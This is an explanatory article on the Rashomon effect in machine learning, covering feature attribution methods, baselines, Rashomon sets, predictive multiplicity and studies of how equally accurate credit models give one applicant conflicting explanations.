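# The Rashomon Effect and Conflicting Explanations of a Single Automated Decision

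## Models, decisions and feature attributions

In machine learning, the Rashomon effect is the existence of many different models that are about equally accurate on the same data. It is one of several ways an automated decision about one person can have conflicting explanations. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes an applicant, Alice, whose loan request is turned down by a credit-risk model. SHAP, an explanation tool, lists the amount of credit, Alice's existing credit lines and the length of the loan as the factors that weighed most in the refusal. A second run of SHAP on the same model and application puts three different factors at the top: savings, the checking account and credit history.

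If Alice goes by the first list, she should ask for less money, but if she goes by the second, she should save for a year and apply again.

The lender could have obtained a second explanation by rerunning the explanation tool, training another model that was just as accurate, or picking a different tool. If a language model made the decision, the lender could also have asked it twice to explain the decision.

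### From past cases to a decision

A model here is a function $f$ that takes a list of features $x = (x_1, \dots, x_d)$ and returns a number, the score. A feature is one item of input about the person or case, such as income or a pixel. A developer chooses a general form for the function, such as a weighted sum, a decision tree or a neural network, and a training program adjusts the free numbers in that form until the scores match the known outcomes of past cases as closely as possible. For a loan model, the past cases are earlier borrowers and the outcome is whether they repaid. The developer then checks the model's accuracy on cases not used in training.

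Developers make many choices when building a model. In *Systemizing Multiplicity*, a review of 80 papers, Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi (2025) divide these choices into intentional, conventional and arbitrary ones, but note that most real choices are a mixture. The random seed, a number that starts the random draws used in training, is among the most arbitrary. Changing it can produce a different function with similar accuracy. The deployed model is the one function the lender uses.

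The lender turns a score into a decision by setting a threshold. If it refuses everyone whose risk score is above 0.5, applicants at 0.51 and 0.98 are both refused. The methods described below mostly explain the score and leave out the threshold, which doesn't quite match what an applicant wants to know. Existing debt might account for 0.3 of a score of 0.98, which is a large share, but without it the score would still be 0.68 and the lender would still refuse the applicant.

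### What an explanation of one decision is

An explanation of one decision differs from a description of the whole model. Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues (2009), in *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions*, call the latter an "ensemble view" and use a toy problem to show how it can mislead. Their model classifies points as inside or outside a triangle. The horizontal and vertical coordinates matter equally across all points, but only one of them makes any difference for a point near the triangle's horizontal or vertical edge. Similarly, income may be the most useful feature across all loan applicants but play no part in the refusal of someone who earns plenty.

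A lender could give several kinds of explanation for a decision, such as a rule, a comparable past case, or the smallest change that would have reversed the outcome. Much of the research on conflicting explanations concerns one kind, the feature attribution. This is a list of numbers $\phi = (\phi_1, \dots, \phi_d)$, one for each feature, giving its contribution to one output of the model. For an image, researchers draw these numbers as a picture, called an attribution map or saliency map.

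An attribution describes the model. A large positive attribution for existing debt means that debt raised this model's score for this applicant, not that debt causes people to default. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, regard confusing the two as a major source of misreading in high-stakes settings.

### Five feature attributions

Sarpong and Commey compare methods using the function $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 x_2$ at the point $(1, 1)$, which can be read as a simple loan model. Let $x_1$ be the applicant's existing debt and $x_2$ the size of the loan, both on a scale from 0 to 1. Under this model, neither debt nor a large loan is a risk on its own, but the two together are. An applicant with $x = (1, 1)$ gets a risk score of 1 and is refused. The question is how much of that score to attribute to the debt.

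**Gradient.** The oldest of the five answers is to ask how fast the score would move if a feature went up by a very small amount:

$$\phi_i = \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

Baehrens and colleagues proposed the gradient as the explanation of a single decision. For each feature, the sign of the gradient shows whether raising the feature raises or lowers the score, and its size shows how strongly. The idea comes from linear models, where the gradient is the list of weights. A complicated function also looks nearly linear close enough to any one point. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) applied the idea to image classifiers in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*. They took the size of the gradient at each pixel, kept the largest value over the colour channels, and drew the result as a map.

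For the loan model the gradient is $(x_2, x_1)$, which here is $(1, 1)$, so debt and loan size count equally. But a gradient measures only the effect of small changes around the input. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives a one-feature function that rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, although the output depends only on $x$. Similarly, if an applicant were so deep in debt that a little more made no difference, the gradient would wrongly suggest that debt had no bearing on the decision.

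**Occlusion.** A blunter approach is to remove the feature and see what changes. Since a model needs some number in every slot, "remove" means replacing the applicant's value $x_i$ with a reference value $x'_i$:

$$\phi_i = f(x) - f(x \text{ with } x_i \text{ replaced by } x'_i)$$

For images, the usual practice is to slide a blank patch across the picture and record how much the score drops at each position. With 0 as the reference value, removing the loan applicant's debt moves the score from 1 to 0, and so does shrinking the loan. Each feature gets a contribution of 1, so the two add up to 2 even though the whole score was only 1. The opposite failure would occur if the model refused people for high debt *or* a large loan. Removing one would leave the other in place, so the score would not change and both features would get zero.

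Many feature attribution methods work by removing features. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) describes 26 of them in a single framework, where they differ in how they remove a feature, which model behaviour they examine, and how they summarise the effects.

**LIME.** The name stands for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, and the method is due to Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*. LIME removes features in random combinations and fits a simple model to what comes out. In more detail:

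1. Describe the case as a string of ones, one for each feature (or each word of a text, or each patch of an image).
2. Switch random selections of them to zero, which gives many altered cases. In an image, zero means greying the patch out.
3. Run the real model on every altered case.
4. Fit a linear model to those scores, giving more weight to altered cases that resemble the original. Its coefficients are the attributions.

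As a formula, LIME looks for the simple model $g$ that minimises

$$\sum_{z'} \pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z) - g(z')\bigr)^2 + \Omega(g), \qquad \pi_x(z) = \exp\!\left(-\frac{D(x,z)^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

Here $z'$ is a string of zeros and ones, $z$ is the altered case it represents, $D$ is a measure of distance, and $\Omega$ is a penalty that keeps $g$ simple, typically by capping its number of features. The width $\sigma$ sets how quickly the weight falls with distance.

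Ribeiro and colleagues require only that $g$ approximate the model well near the case being explained, which they call local fidelity. The user sets the width of this neighbourhood, $\sigma$, and that choice affects the attributions. The loan model has only four on-off combinations, so the fit is easy to do by hand. With a constant term, no penalty and straight-line distance, each feature gets $1/(1+q)$, where $q = \exp(-1/\sigma^2)$. A very wide neighbourhood gives each feature about one half, and a very narrow one gives each nearly 1. With more than a handful of features, LIME works from a random sample of the combinations, so a second run may return slightly different numbers.

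**Shapley values.** These come from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley proposed them in 1953 as a way to divide the winnings of a team among its members. The features are now the team and the score is the winnings. Write $v(S)$ for the score when the model has only the features in the set $S$ to go on. The Shapley value of feature $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

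where $N$ is the set of all $d$ features. The bracket is what feature $i$ adds to a group that lacks it. The fraction in front is less mysterious than it looks. Imagine the features arriving one at a time in random order; the fraction is the chance that exactly the members of $S$ have arrived before $i$. So the Shapley value is the average rise in the score at the moment when feature $i$ comes in. In the loan model, if debt arrives first the score stays at 0, and it jumps to 1 when the loan size follows. In the other order debt gets the credit for the jump. The average is one half each.

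This rule is attractive because of a uniqueness theorem. Once $v$ is given, it is the only rule under which the shares add up to the total, interchangeable features get equal shares, a feature that never changes the score gets nothing, and attributions combine linearly when models do. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) bases SHAP, the family of tools that estimate Shapley values, on a theorem of this type.

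The theorem does not specify $v$, however. Lundberg and Lee define $v(S)$ as the model's expected score given the applicant's values for the features in $S$. To compute this, they often assume that features are independent and fill in the missing values from other people's files. This gives the same $v$ only if the features really are independent, and income and savings rarely are. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, examine several definitions of $v$ and conclude that the differences between them make the uniqueness result meaningless. That seems a fair criticism of anyone who writes "the Shapley value" without specifying $v$.

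Cost is the other difficulty. Twenty features already have more than a million subsets, so most SHAP tools sample. One of them, Kernel SHAP, uses the same regression as LIME with other weights. Lundberg and Lee point out that the weights in LIME are heuristic, and they work out which weights would make the regression return Shapley values exactly. A combination that keeps $k$ of the $d$ features has to get the weight

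$$\frac{d-1}{\binom{d}{k}\,k\,(d-k)}$$

Combinations with almost everything or almost nothing switched off therefore count the most, whereas LIME favours only those that are nearly intact.

**Integrated gradients.** Sundararajan and colleagues designed this method to repair the gradient's blindness on flat stretches. Instead of measuring the gradient only at the applicant's own position, start from a reference input $x'$, walk in a straight line to $x$, and collect the gradient all along the way:

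$$\phi_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\bigl(x' + \alpha(x - x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

The number $\alpha$ runs from 0 at the start of the walk to 1 at the end. In practice a computer replaces the integral with a sum over 20 to 300 steps. For the loan applicant, when the walk starts from $(0,0)$, the gradient for debt at each point equals $\alpha$. The average of $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 is one half, so debt gets one half, and loan size gets the same.

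These add up to 1 because integrated gradients satisfy completeness, which means that the attributions of a case add up to the model's output minus its output at the reference input. Each small step of the walk changes the score a little, the gradients divide that change among the features, and the changes add up to the whole difference. Shapley values are also complete, but plain gradients and occlusion are not, as the total of 2 showed.

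Completeness fixes the sum of the attributions but not how that sum is divided among the features. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a function that returns the smaller of its two inputs, with $x = (1, 3)$ and a starting point of $(0, 0)$. Integrated gradients assign all the credit to the first feature because it is the smaller one all along the path from the starting point to $x$. Shapley values assign half to each feature. Both answers account for the full score, and Sundararajan and colleagues consider it "somewhat subjective" to prefer one of them.

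### The baseline

Occlusion, LIME, Shapley values and integrated gradients all need something to represent a feature's absence; only the plain gradient does not. The baseline is the reference input, or set of inputs, with which a method compares the case. Sundararajan and colleagues justify using a baseline by arguing that people assign blame to a cause by comparing what happened with what would have happened without it.

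Common baselines are a row of zeros, the average applicant, a sample of past applicants or, for pictures, a blurred copy. Sundararajan and colleagues think that most neural networks have a natural baseline, an input for which the prediction is neutral, and they suggest a black image for object recognition. With that baseline, $x_i - x'_i$ in their formula is zero for any black pixel in the photograph, so the pixel gets no credit even if the model recognised the object by its blackness. A neutral baseline is harder to find for tables of personal data, where no age or postcode is obviously neutral. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) points out that such data rarely have a neutral reference point, and that moving between zero, mean and median can fundamentally change the attribution.

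The loan model shows how much attributions can depend on the baseline. Suppose the model, the applicant and the method (integrated gradients) stay the same, but the baseline moves from $(0, 0)$, a person with no debt who wants a tiny loan, to $(1, 0)$, a person with the applicant's debt who wants a tiny loan. The attributions change from one half each to $(0, 1)$, so the size of the loan now receives all of the attribution. Sarpong and Commey call both answers valid, each for its own comparison. The first explains why the applicant's result differs from that of a debt-free person who wants very little, and the second why it differs from that of someone who wants equally little but owes as much as the applicant. An applicant who receives only the numbers cannot tell which comparison the lender used.

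Changing the baseline thus changes the estimand, the exact quantity that a method tries to compute, which is why Hwang and colleagues count the reference data as part of the estimand. Sampling error leaves the estimand the same, but the computed value is off by a different amount on each run. A user will find the two effects hard to tell apart when a tool draws a new small sample of past applicants as its reference set on every run, as in Alice's case.

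### Where the name comes from

In 1922 Ryūnosuke Akutagawa published "In a Grove", a short story made up of seven testimonies about a samurai found dead in a bamboo grove. A bandit confesses to killing him in a duel, the samurai's wife confesses to stabbing him, and the dead man, speaking through a medium, says he killed himself. Akutagawa never reveals which account is true. Akira Kurosawa turned the story into the film *Rashomon* in 1950, and "Rashomon effect" became a common name for contradictory accounts of one event.

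The statistician Leo Breiman (2001) brought the term "Rashomon effect" into modelling in *Statistical Modeling*, an essay on what he called the two cultures of the field. He argued against colleagues who assume that a certain kind of equation produced their data, fit the equation, and then draw conclusions about the world from its coefficients. His example is a search for the best linear equation that uses five out of 30 variables. There are about 140,000 sets of five, and usually many of them come within one percent of the lowest error. He prints three such equations. Two of them share only the eighth variable, with a weight of −0.6 in one and −13.2 in the other, and the third shares no variable with either. He writes that each equation "tells a different story about which variables are important."

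Breiman was concerned with knowledge of nature. Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, explains the consequence for his opponents: if many models are equally good, a modeller cannot determine which of them generated the data. A refused applicant's case is different, because the lender knows which model produced the score and can run it as often as it likes. Explanations of the decision can still conflict, as they did for Alice. The film is also a looser analogy than it sounds. Breiman remembers its witnesses as reporting the same facts but telling different stories about them, while Akutagawa's witnesses disagree about who did the killing. At most one of their accounts of the death is true, whereas three equally accurate equations can each have a correct explanation, because each explanation describes a different equation.

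### Four kinds of conflict

The terminology is not settled. Ganesh and colleagues distinguish predictive multiplicity, where equally accurate models give the same person different decisions, from conflicts between the explanations those models yield. Hwang and colleagues reserve "explanation multiplicity" for variation in explanations across repeated runs of one pipeline on one query. In its broadest sense, the phrase covers any case in which one decision receives several defensible but different explanations. This sense fits an applicant's situation, because a person with two conflicting letters does not much care which component of the system caused the conflict.

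The source of a conflict between explanations matters to anyone who wants to measure or reduce it, and can be identified by checking what changed from one explanation to the next. Language models add another source because they generate text partly at random. A model can write a rationale for its own answer, and repeating the request can produce a different rationale.

| Kind of conflict | What varies | What stays fixed |
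|---|---|---|
| Model retrained (the Rashomon effect) | The trained model, for example through a new random seed or slightly different training data | The applicant, the decision, the approximate accuracy, the explanation method and its settings |
| Method changed (method disagreement) | The explanation method, for example LIME in place of SHAP | The deployed model, the applicant, the score and the decision |
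| Method rerun or reset | On a rerun, only the random draws (run-to-run variation); on a reset, the baseline or another setting, and often the estimand with it | The deployed model, the applicant, the score, the decision and the choice of method |
| Rationale regenerated | The reason that a language model writes, after a new random draw or a reworded request | The language model, the facts of the case and the verdict |

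## Why many different models can be equally accurate

Suppose a lender wants to predict how well applicants will repay and has only two features, income $I$ and savings $S$. Both are standardised, so 0 is the average applicant and −1 is one standard deviation below average. People who earn more tend to save more, and the correlation between income and savings is 0.95. The outcome, a measure of repayment, is $I + S$ plus random noise with a variance of 4, which nothing on the application form can predict.

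Suppose an outcome is the sum of income $I$, savings $S$ and independent noise with a variance of 4, where $I$ and $S$ are standardized and have a correlation of 0.95. The scoring rules $I + S$, $2I$ and $2S$ then predict the outcome almost equally well. The variance of $I + S$ is $1 + 1 + 2 \times 0.95 = 3.9$, so the outcome has a variance of 7.9. The only error in $I + S$ is the noise, so its mean squared error is 4 and it explains $3.9/7.9$ of the variance, or 49.4 percent. The rule $2I$ adds the error $S - I$, which has a variance of only $2 - 1.9 = 0.1$. Its mean squared error is 4.1, and it explains 48.1 percent of the variance, as does $2S$ by symmetry.

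An applicant at $(-1, -1)$ scores −2 under all three rules. A lender that refuses everyone below −1.5 will refuse this person whichever rule it uses, but the attributions differ:

| Rule | Variance explained | Score | Attribution to income | Attribution to savings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2I$ | 48.1% | −2 | −2 | 0 |
| $2S$ | 48.1% | −2 | 0 | −2 |
| $I + S$ | 49.4% | −2 | −1 | −1 |

The baseline here is the average applicant. In a linear rule, a feature's attribution is its weight times the difference between the applicant's value for that feature and the baseline value. Occlusion, integrated gradients and the version of SHAP that treats features as independent all give this same result, so the conflict between explanations comes entirely from the choice of rule.

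### The Rashomon set and its tolerance

The Rashomon set contains all models of a given class whose error lies within a stated tolerance of the best. In the notation of Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2022), in *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models*, slightly simplified, it is

$$\mathcal{R}(\varepsilon) = \{\, f \in \mathcal{F} : \hat{L}(f) \le \hat{L}(\hat{f}) + \varepsilon \,\}$$

where $\mathcal{F}$ is the class of models, $\hat{L}$ is the average error on the data at hand, $\hat{f}$ is the model in the class with the lowest error, and $\varepsilon$ is the tolerance. Some researchers make the tolerance relative and admit every model with an error of at most $(1+\varepsilon)$ times the lowest, as *Model Selection and Averaging* (2026) does.

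For linear models, the Rashomon set is an ellipsoid around the best-fitting weights, as Haghighat, Anahideh and Rudin (2026) note in *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set*. In the loan example, with a tolerance of 0.1 in mean squared error, it is a thin ellipse that stretches from $2I$ to $2S$. Inside it, the two weights add up to between about 1.7 and 2.3, while the weight on income can be anything from 0 to 2. The models in the set therefore give this applicant nearly the same score, but they can split the weight between income and savings in almost any way.

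The analyst chooses the tolerance. Marx, Calmon and Ustun (2019), in *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification*, recommend one large enough that the set probably includes the model that will do best in deployment, because a model that is slightly worse on past cases may be better on new ones. A common default is one percent. Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025), in *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, replace the fixed tolerance with a statistical test. They trained 50 neural networks for each of 20 combinations of a medical image dataset and a network design. Only two of the 1,000 networks were detectably worse than the best in their group, even though accuracy varied by as much as 16 percent within a group that classified breast ultrasound scans. However, the test admits more models when there are fewer test cases, and failing to detect a difference on a small test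 set is weak evidence that two models are equally good.

People may also have reasons to prefer a wide or a narrow tolerance. *Be Intentional About Fairness!* (2025) advises companies looking for a less discriminatory model to set the tolerance as wide as they can accept, since a larger set offers more candidates. A lender that wants to present its model as the only reasonable one has reason to prefer a narrow tolerance. *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (2022) reports that the amount of disagreement among competing models varies considerably depending on whether they are selected for near-best training loss, ranking of cases or calibration. The Rashomon set for a loan problem is therefore defined only once someone has chosen the class of models, the error measure and the tolerance.

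### The same recipe with a different seed

A Rashomon set can include models that no ordinary training program would return. Underspecification is a narrower idea about a pipeline, the complete procedure that turns data into a finished model. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a pipeline underspecified when it could return many different models that do equally well on held-out cases from the same source as the training data.

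Fifty copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, were trained on the ImageNet collection of labelled photographs with only the random seed changed. Their accuracy was 75.9 percent, with a spread of about 0.1 points, yet two copies picked at random gave different labels to 16 percent of the test images on average. On heavily pixelated versions of the images, the spread in accuracy rose to 2.4 points. A much larger classifier, which started from a shared pretrained network, did better, but its copies still disagreed on 6.4 percent of the ordinary images.

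D'Amour and colleagues were mainly worried about how a model behaves in conditions that its training data did not cover. The 16 percent figure is more relevant to a refused applicant because it comes from ordinary test images, on which the copies were equally accurate.

### When equally accurate models decide differently

The three loan rules agree about the applicant at $(-1, -1)$ but disagree about one at $(-1, 0)$, who has a low income but average savings. The scores are −2, 0 and −1, so with a threshold of −1.5 only the rule $2I$ leads to a refusal. With a correlation of 0.95 such people are rare, so getting them wrong reduces accuracy very little.

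This is predictive multiplicity, which Marx and colleagues measure in two ways. Let $h_0$ be the model that the developer would normally deploy, and let $\mathcal{R}(\varepsilon)$ contain every model whose error rate is at most $\varepsilon$ higher. Ambiguity is the share of people whose decision at least one competing model would change:

$$\alpha_\varepsilon = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \max_{h \in \mathcal{R}(\varepsilon)} \mathbb{1}[h(x_i) \neq h_0(x_i)]$$

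Discrepancy is the largest share of decisions that would change if the developer switched to a single competing model:

$$\delta_\varepsilon = \max_{h \in \mathcal{R}(\varepsilon)} \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}[h(x_i) \neq h_0(x_i)]$$

Their toy case shows how far apart discrepancy and ambiguity can be. Take 100 people in four groups of 25, according to two yes-or-no features, and suppose the outcome is positive for those who have exactly one of the two. No linear rule gets all four groups right, but four different linear rules each get three right, and each fails on a different group. All four are 75 percent accurate, the best a linear rule can do. Any two of them disagree about 50 people, so the discrepancy is 50 percent. But everyone's prediction depends on which rule the developer picks, so the ambiguity is 100 percent.

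Marx and colleagues fitted their own linear models to predict rearrest for 5,380 people in the COMPAS dataset, which the news organisation ProPublica compiled to study a risk score used in American courts. For each person, they searched for the most accurate linear model that would reverse the best model's prediction, and checked whether its error was within one percentage point of the best model's. It was for 44 percent of people, a share called the ambiguity. The discrepancy, which is the largest share of predictions that switching to a single such model could change, was 17 percent. Across eight datasets on reoffending and missed court dates, ambiguity at the same tolerance ranged from 4 to 53 percent.

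The 44 percent figure counts everyone whom any competing model would treat differently, even if a developer would be unlikely to find that model. When Marx and colleagues instead fitted 1,100 models by varying the settings of standard software, they found an ambiguity of only 10 percent and a discrepancy of 7 percent. These lower figures are probably closer to what a developer would notice in practice, but they don't rule out the other conflicts. The best COMPAS model was also wrong about a third of the time, which leaves a lot of room for disagreement. Two models can give different yes-or-no answers only where one of them is wrong, so discrepancy cannot exceed $2\hat{L}(h_0) + \varepsilon$, which is about 66 percent here. For a model with 1 percent error and the same tolerance, the limit would be 3 percent.

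A large Rashomon set doesn't guarantee many conflicting decisions. In *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026) trained pools of 100 neural networks, varying one source of randomness at a time. Changing the initial weights often left fewer networks within the tolerance than changing the order of the training data, but the predictions of those that remained differed more. They treat differences in the evidence behind identical predictions as a separate matter. The applicant at $(-1,-1)$ is an example, since the models make the same decision for completely different reasons.

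### Where near-ties come from

In *Why are there many equally good models?*, Parikh (2026) sorts the causes of the Rashomon effect largely by whether more data would remove them. Statistical causes, such as small samples and noise, fade as data accumulate. Structural causes, such as unmeasured variables, remain no matter how much data of the same kind the analyst collects. Procedural causes come from the developer's own choices, such as stopping training early.

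Correlated features, the cause in the loan example, also occur in medicine. Genetic risk scores add up the effects of many genetic variants, and large clusters of these variants are so strongly correlated that analysts usually keep one representative of each. D'Amour and colleagues built 1,000 scores for pressure inside the eye, each using different representatives. The scores performed about equally well on British patients like those in the training data. Performance varied far more on patients whom the study classed as non-British, and a score's rank in one group was only weakly correlated with its rank in the other (0.135). The loan rules would likewise differ in accuracy in a town where people earned well but saved little.

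Noise makes such rules hard to tell apart. Without noise in the loan example, $I + S$ would predict every outcome perfectly, and a single applicant with unequal income and savings would rule out $2I$. With noise, $I + S$ has an error of 4 and $2I$ has an error of 4.1. If all quantities are normally distributed, the lender needs about 650 test cases before the expected gap between these errors is twice its standard error.

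*A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (2023) describes how noise can indirectly increase the fraction of models that are close to the best, which is called the Rashomon ratio. Noisy outcomes make the measured error vary more from sample to sample, so complicated models do worse on new cases than on the cases they were trained on. The analyst notices this overfitting and switches to a simpler class of models, where the ratio is usually larger. The paper includes a proof that the ratio grows in one special case, ridge regression with noise added to the features. But a rising ratio doesn't by itself show that there are more good models, because the ratio can also rise when the class shrinks.

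Many models can also be equally accurate without noise in the data. Almost any method can classify MNIST, a clean set of handwritten digits, because the digits are easy to tell apart. Rudin, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models*, cite it as a case of a large Rashomon effect, whereas Parikh lists well-separated classes among the things that reduce multiplicity. Both can be right if the former are counting accurate models and the latter is counting conflicting predictions. Many models fit the digits well, but they make so few mistakes that their predictions rarely differ.

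Too little data has a similar effect to noise. Parikh cites a standard result that the gap between a model's error on the sample and its error in the population shrinks roughly in proportion to $\sqrt{d/n}$, where $d$ measures the complexity of the class and $n$ is the number of cases. Models whose true errors differ by less than this gap are hard to tell apart, and halving this gap takes four times as much data. Parikh concludes that this kind of multiplicity vanishes with unlimited data. The uncertainty about which model is best does vanish, but with a fixed tolerance of 0.1, $2I$ and $2S$ stay in the loan example's Rashomon set however much data is collected, because their true errors are within that tolerance of the lowest.

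Sometimes more data of the same kind can't show which model is right. D'Amour and colleagues describe an epidemic model with two unknowns, the rate of transmission and the length of infection. Early case counts show only how fast the epidemic is growing, and many pairs of values produce the same growth. Two pairs that fit the early counts equally well can predict peaks that differ by orders of magnitude.

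Symmetry in the class of models also creates exact ties, but many of these are harmless. Swapping two neurons in a layer of a neural network, along with their connections, changes the list of weights but not the function the network computes. A layer of $k$ neurons has $k!$ such arrangements, which is more than 3.6 million for ten neurons. All of them give an applicant the same score and the same feature attributions, since the usual attribution methods depend only on the function. Ties between different functions are more troublesome in neural networks. The error surface has many low points, often at nearly the same height, and the random seed affects where training ends up.

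A developer's restrictions on the model can also produce a tie. If the lender insists on a simple rule with only one feature, the best rule based on income is exactly as good as the best rule based on savings. The lasso, a popular method for fitting linear models with few features, tends to keep one feature from a correlated group more or less arbitrarily.

### Listing the set and sampling it

For decision trees, which reach a prediction through a series of yes-or-no questions, a computer can sometimes list the whole Rashomon set. The number of possible trees is finite, but too large for any program to check them one at a time. *ArborEnum* (Heile, McTavish and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate of $8.4 \times 10^{18}$ trees with up to four levels of questions about 20 yes-or-no features.

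The algorithms give each tree a score, where lower is better, by adding the number of mistakes to a penalty for every leaf (an end point of the tree). They set a limit slightly above the lowest possible score. They then choose a first question and work out the lowest score that any tree starting with it could achieve. If that score is over the limit, they discard all those trees at once. Otherwise, they repeat this on each branch. Many trees share the same subtrees, so the algorithms store each subtree once and link to it.

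The first such algorithm for trees, TreeFARMS, appeared in 2022, and Rudin and colleagues display 1,365 good trees that it found for the COMPAS data. *SORTeD Rashomon Sets of Sparse Decision Trees* (2025) describes a method that produces the trees from best to worst, so the user can stop after any number. These methods needed yes-or-no features, so a number such as income had to be divided into a few bands beforehand. ArborEnum works with the numbers directly. If the best tree that splits on income at 30,000 makes ten mistakes more than the limit allows, moving the cut-off past fewer than ten people can't bring it within the limit, so the program skips those cut-offs. Heile and colleagues found that coarse bands can miss many good trees, some important features and some conflicting predictions. Even an exact list is complete only for trees of the chosen depth on the chosen features.

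For neural networks nobody can make such a list, because the weights vary continuously and the error surface is too complicated. Researchers train a number of networks and keep the accurate ones, which Apicella and colleagues call an empirical Rashomon set. Researchers usually vary the networks by changing the random seed. *Parameter-Efficient Construction of the Rashomon Slice for Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) mentions other methods, such as randomly switching off neurons when the network makes a prediction, or perturbing its last layer. Any such sample can reveal a conflict but can't rule one out. Lockfisch and colleagues randomised only the starting weights of the last layer, and their 50 networks still failed to agree on 1.2 to 50 percent of images, depending on the dataset and design. Adding more networks to the sample could only raise these shares.

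### Opportunity or arbitrariness

Rudin and colleagues consider the Rashomon effect more helpful than troubling. Their main example is a loan dataset with 23 features from the credit-scoring company FICO. Seven kinds of model, including a neural network and boosted trees, reached accuracies between 69.7 and 73.8 percent. The most accurate model was simple enough for a person to read, and a single decision tree with seven leaves reached about 72 percent.

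Rudin and colleagues argue that if every complicated model has a simple counterpart that behaves almost identically, a Rashomon set that covers a large region of the complicated models must also contain simple ones. A lender could list the accurate simple models and choose one that is fair by some measure, or one in which a higher income never counts against an applicant, with little or no loss of accuracy. Since a readable model is its own explanation, Rudin and colleagues want such models to be the default for many high-stakes decisions.

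This is a strong argument against using an opaque model for noisy tabular data, the kind lenders usually use. It is less helpful to an applicant who wants to know why they were refused. All three loan rules are readable, yet they give three different reasons. The FICO models differ in the same way. Scrambling the column for the share of available credit people are using raises the error of logistic regression by 23 percent but has no measurable effect on the most accurate readable model.

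Other researchers emphasize the arbitrariness. Lockfisch and colleagues object that a patient's diagnosis can depend on a random seed, and Ganesh and colleagues repeat a comparison with a judge who decides cases by flipping a coin. The two camps still agree on some points. Lockfisch and colleagues also see a use for conflicts between models, which can help a hospital identify scans that a doctor should look at. Rudin and colleagues accept that equally good models can disagree about individuals, but argue that people should choose among them deliberately.

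But even a deliberate choice may not settle on one model. Using the COMPAS data, Marx and colleagues took the models within one percentage point of the best and looked for the one with the smallest gap in accuracy between African-Americans and other groups. They found 102 models within one percent of the best on that criterion too.

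## Equally accurate models that give one applicant different reasons

A lender that chooses one of many equally accurate models also determines the reasons its applicants will receive. *Implications of Model Indeterminacy for Explanations of Automated Decisions* (Brunet, Anderson and Zemel, 2022) estimates how often those reasons would change if a lender or insurer swapped one such model for another.

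They used three public datasets in which a model predicts a bad outcome: a missed credit card payment (UCI Credit Card), a serious delinquency (Give Me Some Credit) or a car insurance claim (Porto Seguro's Safe Driver Prediction). For each dataset they tried 408 combinations of model type and settings, covering logistic regression and two kinds of neural network. They trained each combination with three random seeds, which made 1,224 models per dataset. From these they formed two groups of near-equals:

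- **The top 36.** These are the best 3 percent of the 1,224 models, ranked by the chance that a model scores a random bad risk above a random good one. They differ in type, settings and seed. They also differ somewhat in training data, because the seed decided which cases went into training.
- **The seed-only group.** These are 100 new models with the best combination of settings and identical training data. Only the seed differs, which sets the initial weights and the order of the data.

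Brunet and colleagues then computed Shapley values under every model for 1,000 people whose records were not used in training. They gave every model the same random samples, so two identical models would have produced identical attributions. This excludes the run-to-run variation that Hwang and colleagues found with a single fixed model. They computed the values twice, once with the average applicant as the baseline and once with a fixed sample of 100 past applicants.

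### How often the reasons changed

Both their main measures use only the $k$ attributions largest in absolute value, since a lender would probably show an applicant only a few. Signed set disagreement is 1 if two explanations have different features in the top $k$, or the same features with different signs, and 0 otherwise. It ignores the order of the features and the exact numbers. Contradicting direction of contribution is 1 if at least one feature from either top $k$ raises the risk in one explanation and lowers it in the other.

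Suppose two models give four features the attributions $(0.4, 0.7, -0.9, -0.1)$ and $(-0.5, 0.8, -0.7, 0.3)$. For $k = 1$ the explanations disagree, because the third feature ranks first under one model and the second feature ranks first under the other, but they don't contradict each other, because both features have the same sign under both models. For $k = 2$ they agree. For $k = 3$ the first feature appears in both top-three lists with opposite signs, so the measures of disagreement and contradiction are both 1.

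Each measure, averaged over all pairs of models and all 1,000 people, estimates the chance that swapping models would change a person's explanation in that way. The table gives the results for the top three features. The first figure in each cell uses the average applicant as the baseline, and the second uses the sample of past applicants.

| Dataset | Models compared | Top three disagree | A top-three feature changes sign |
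|---|---|---|---|
| UCI Credit Card | Top 36 | 83.5% / 79.4% | 46.6% / 36.5% |
| UCI Credit Card | Seed only | 72.1% / 51.1% | 7.9% / 2.3% |
| Give Me Some Credit | Top 36 | 66.9% / 59.9% | 6.6% / 11.1% |
| Give Me Some Credit | Seed only | 54.1% / 35.6% | 3.4% / 2.4% |
| Safe Driver | Top 36 | 78.4% / 76.6% | 19.2% / 13.0% |
| Safe Driver | Seed only | 48.1% / 43.4% | 0.8% / 0.2% |

The top three reasons differed in 35.6 to 83.5 percent of comparisons. This measure is strict because swapping the third and fourth reasons counts as full disagreement, so many people whose top three differed would still have seen two of the same reasons.

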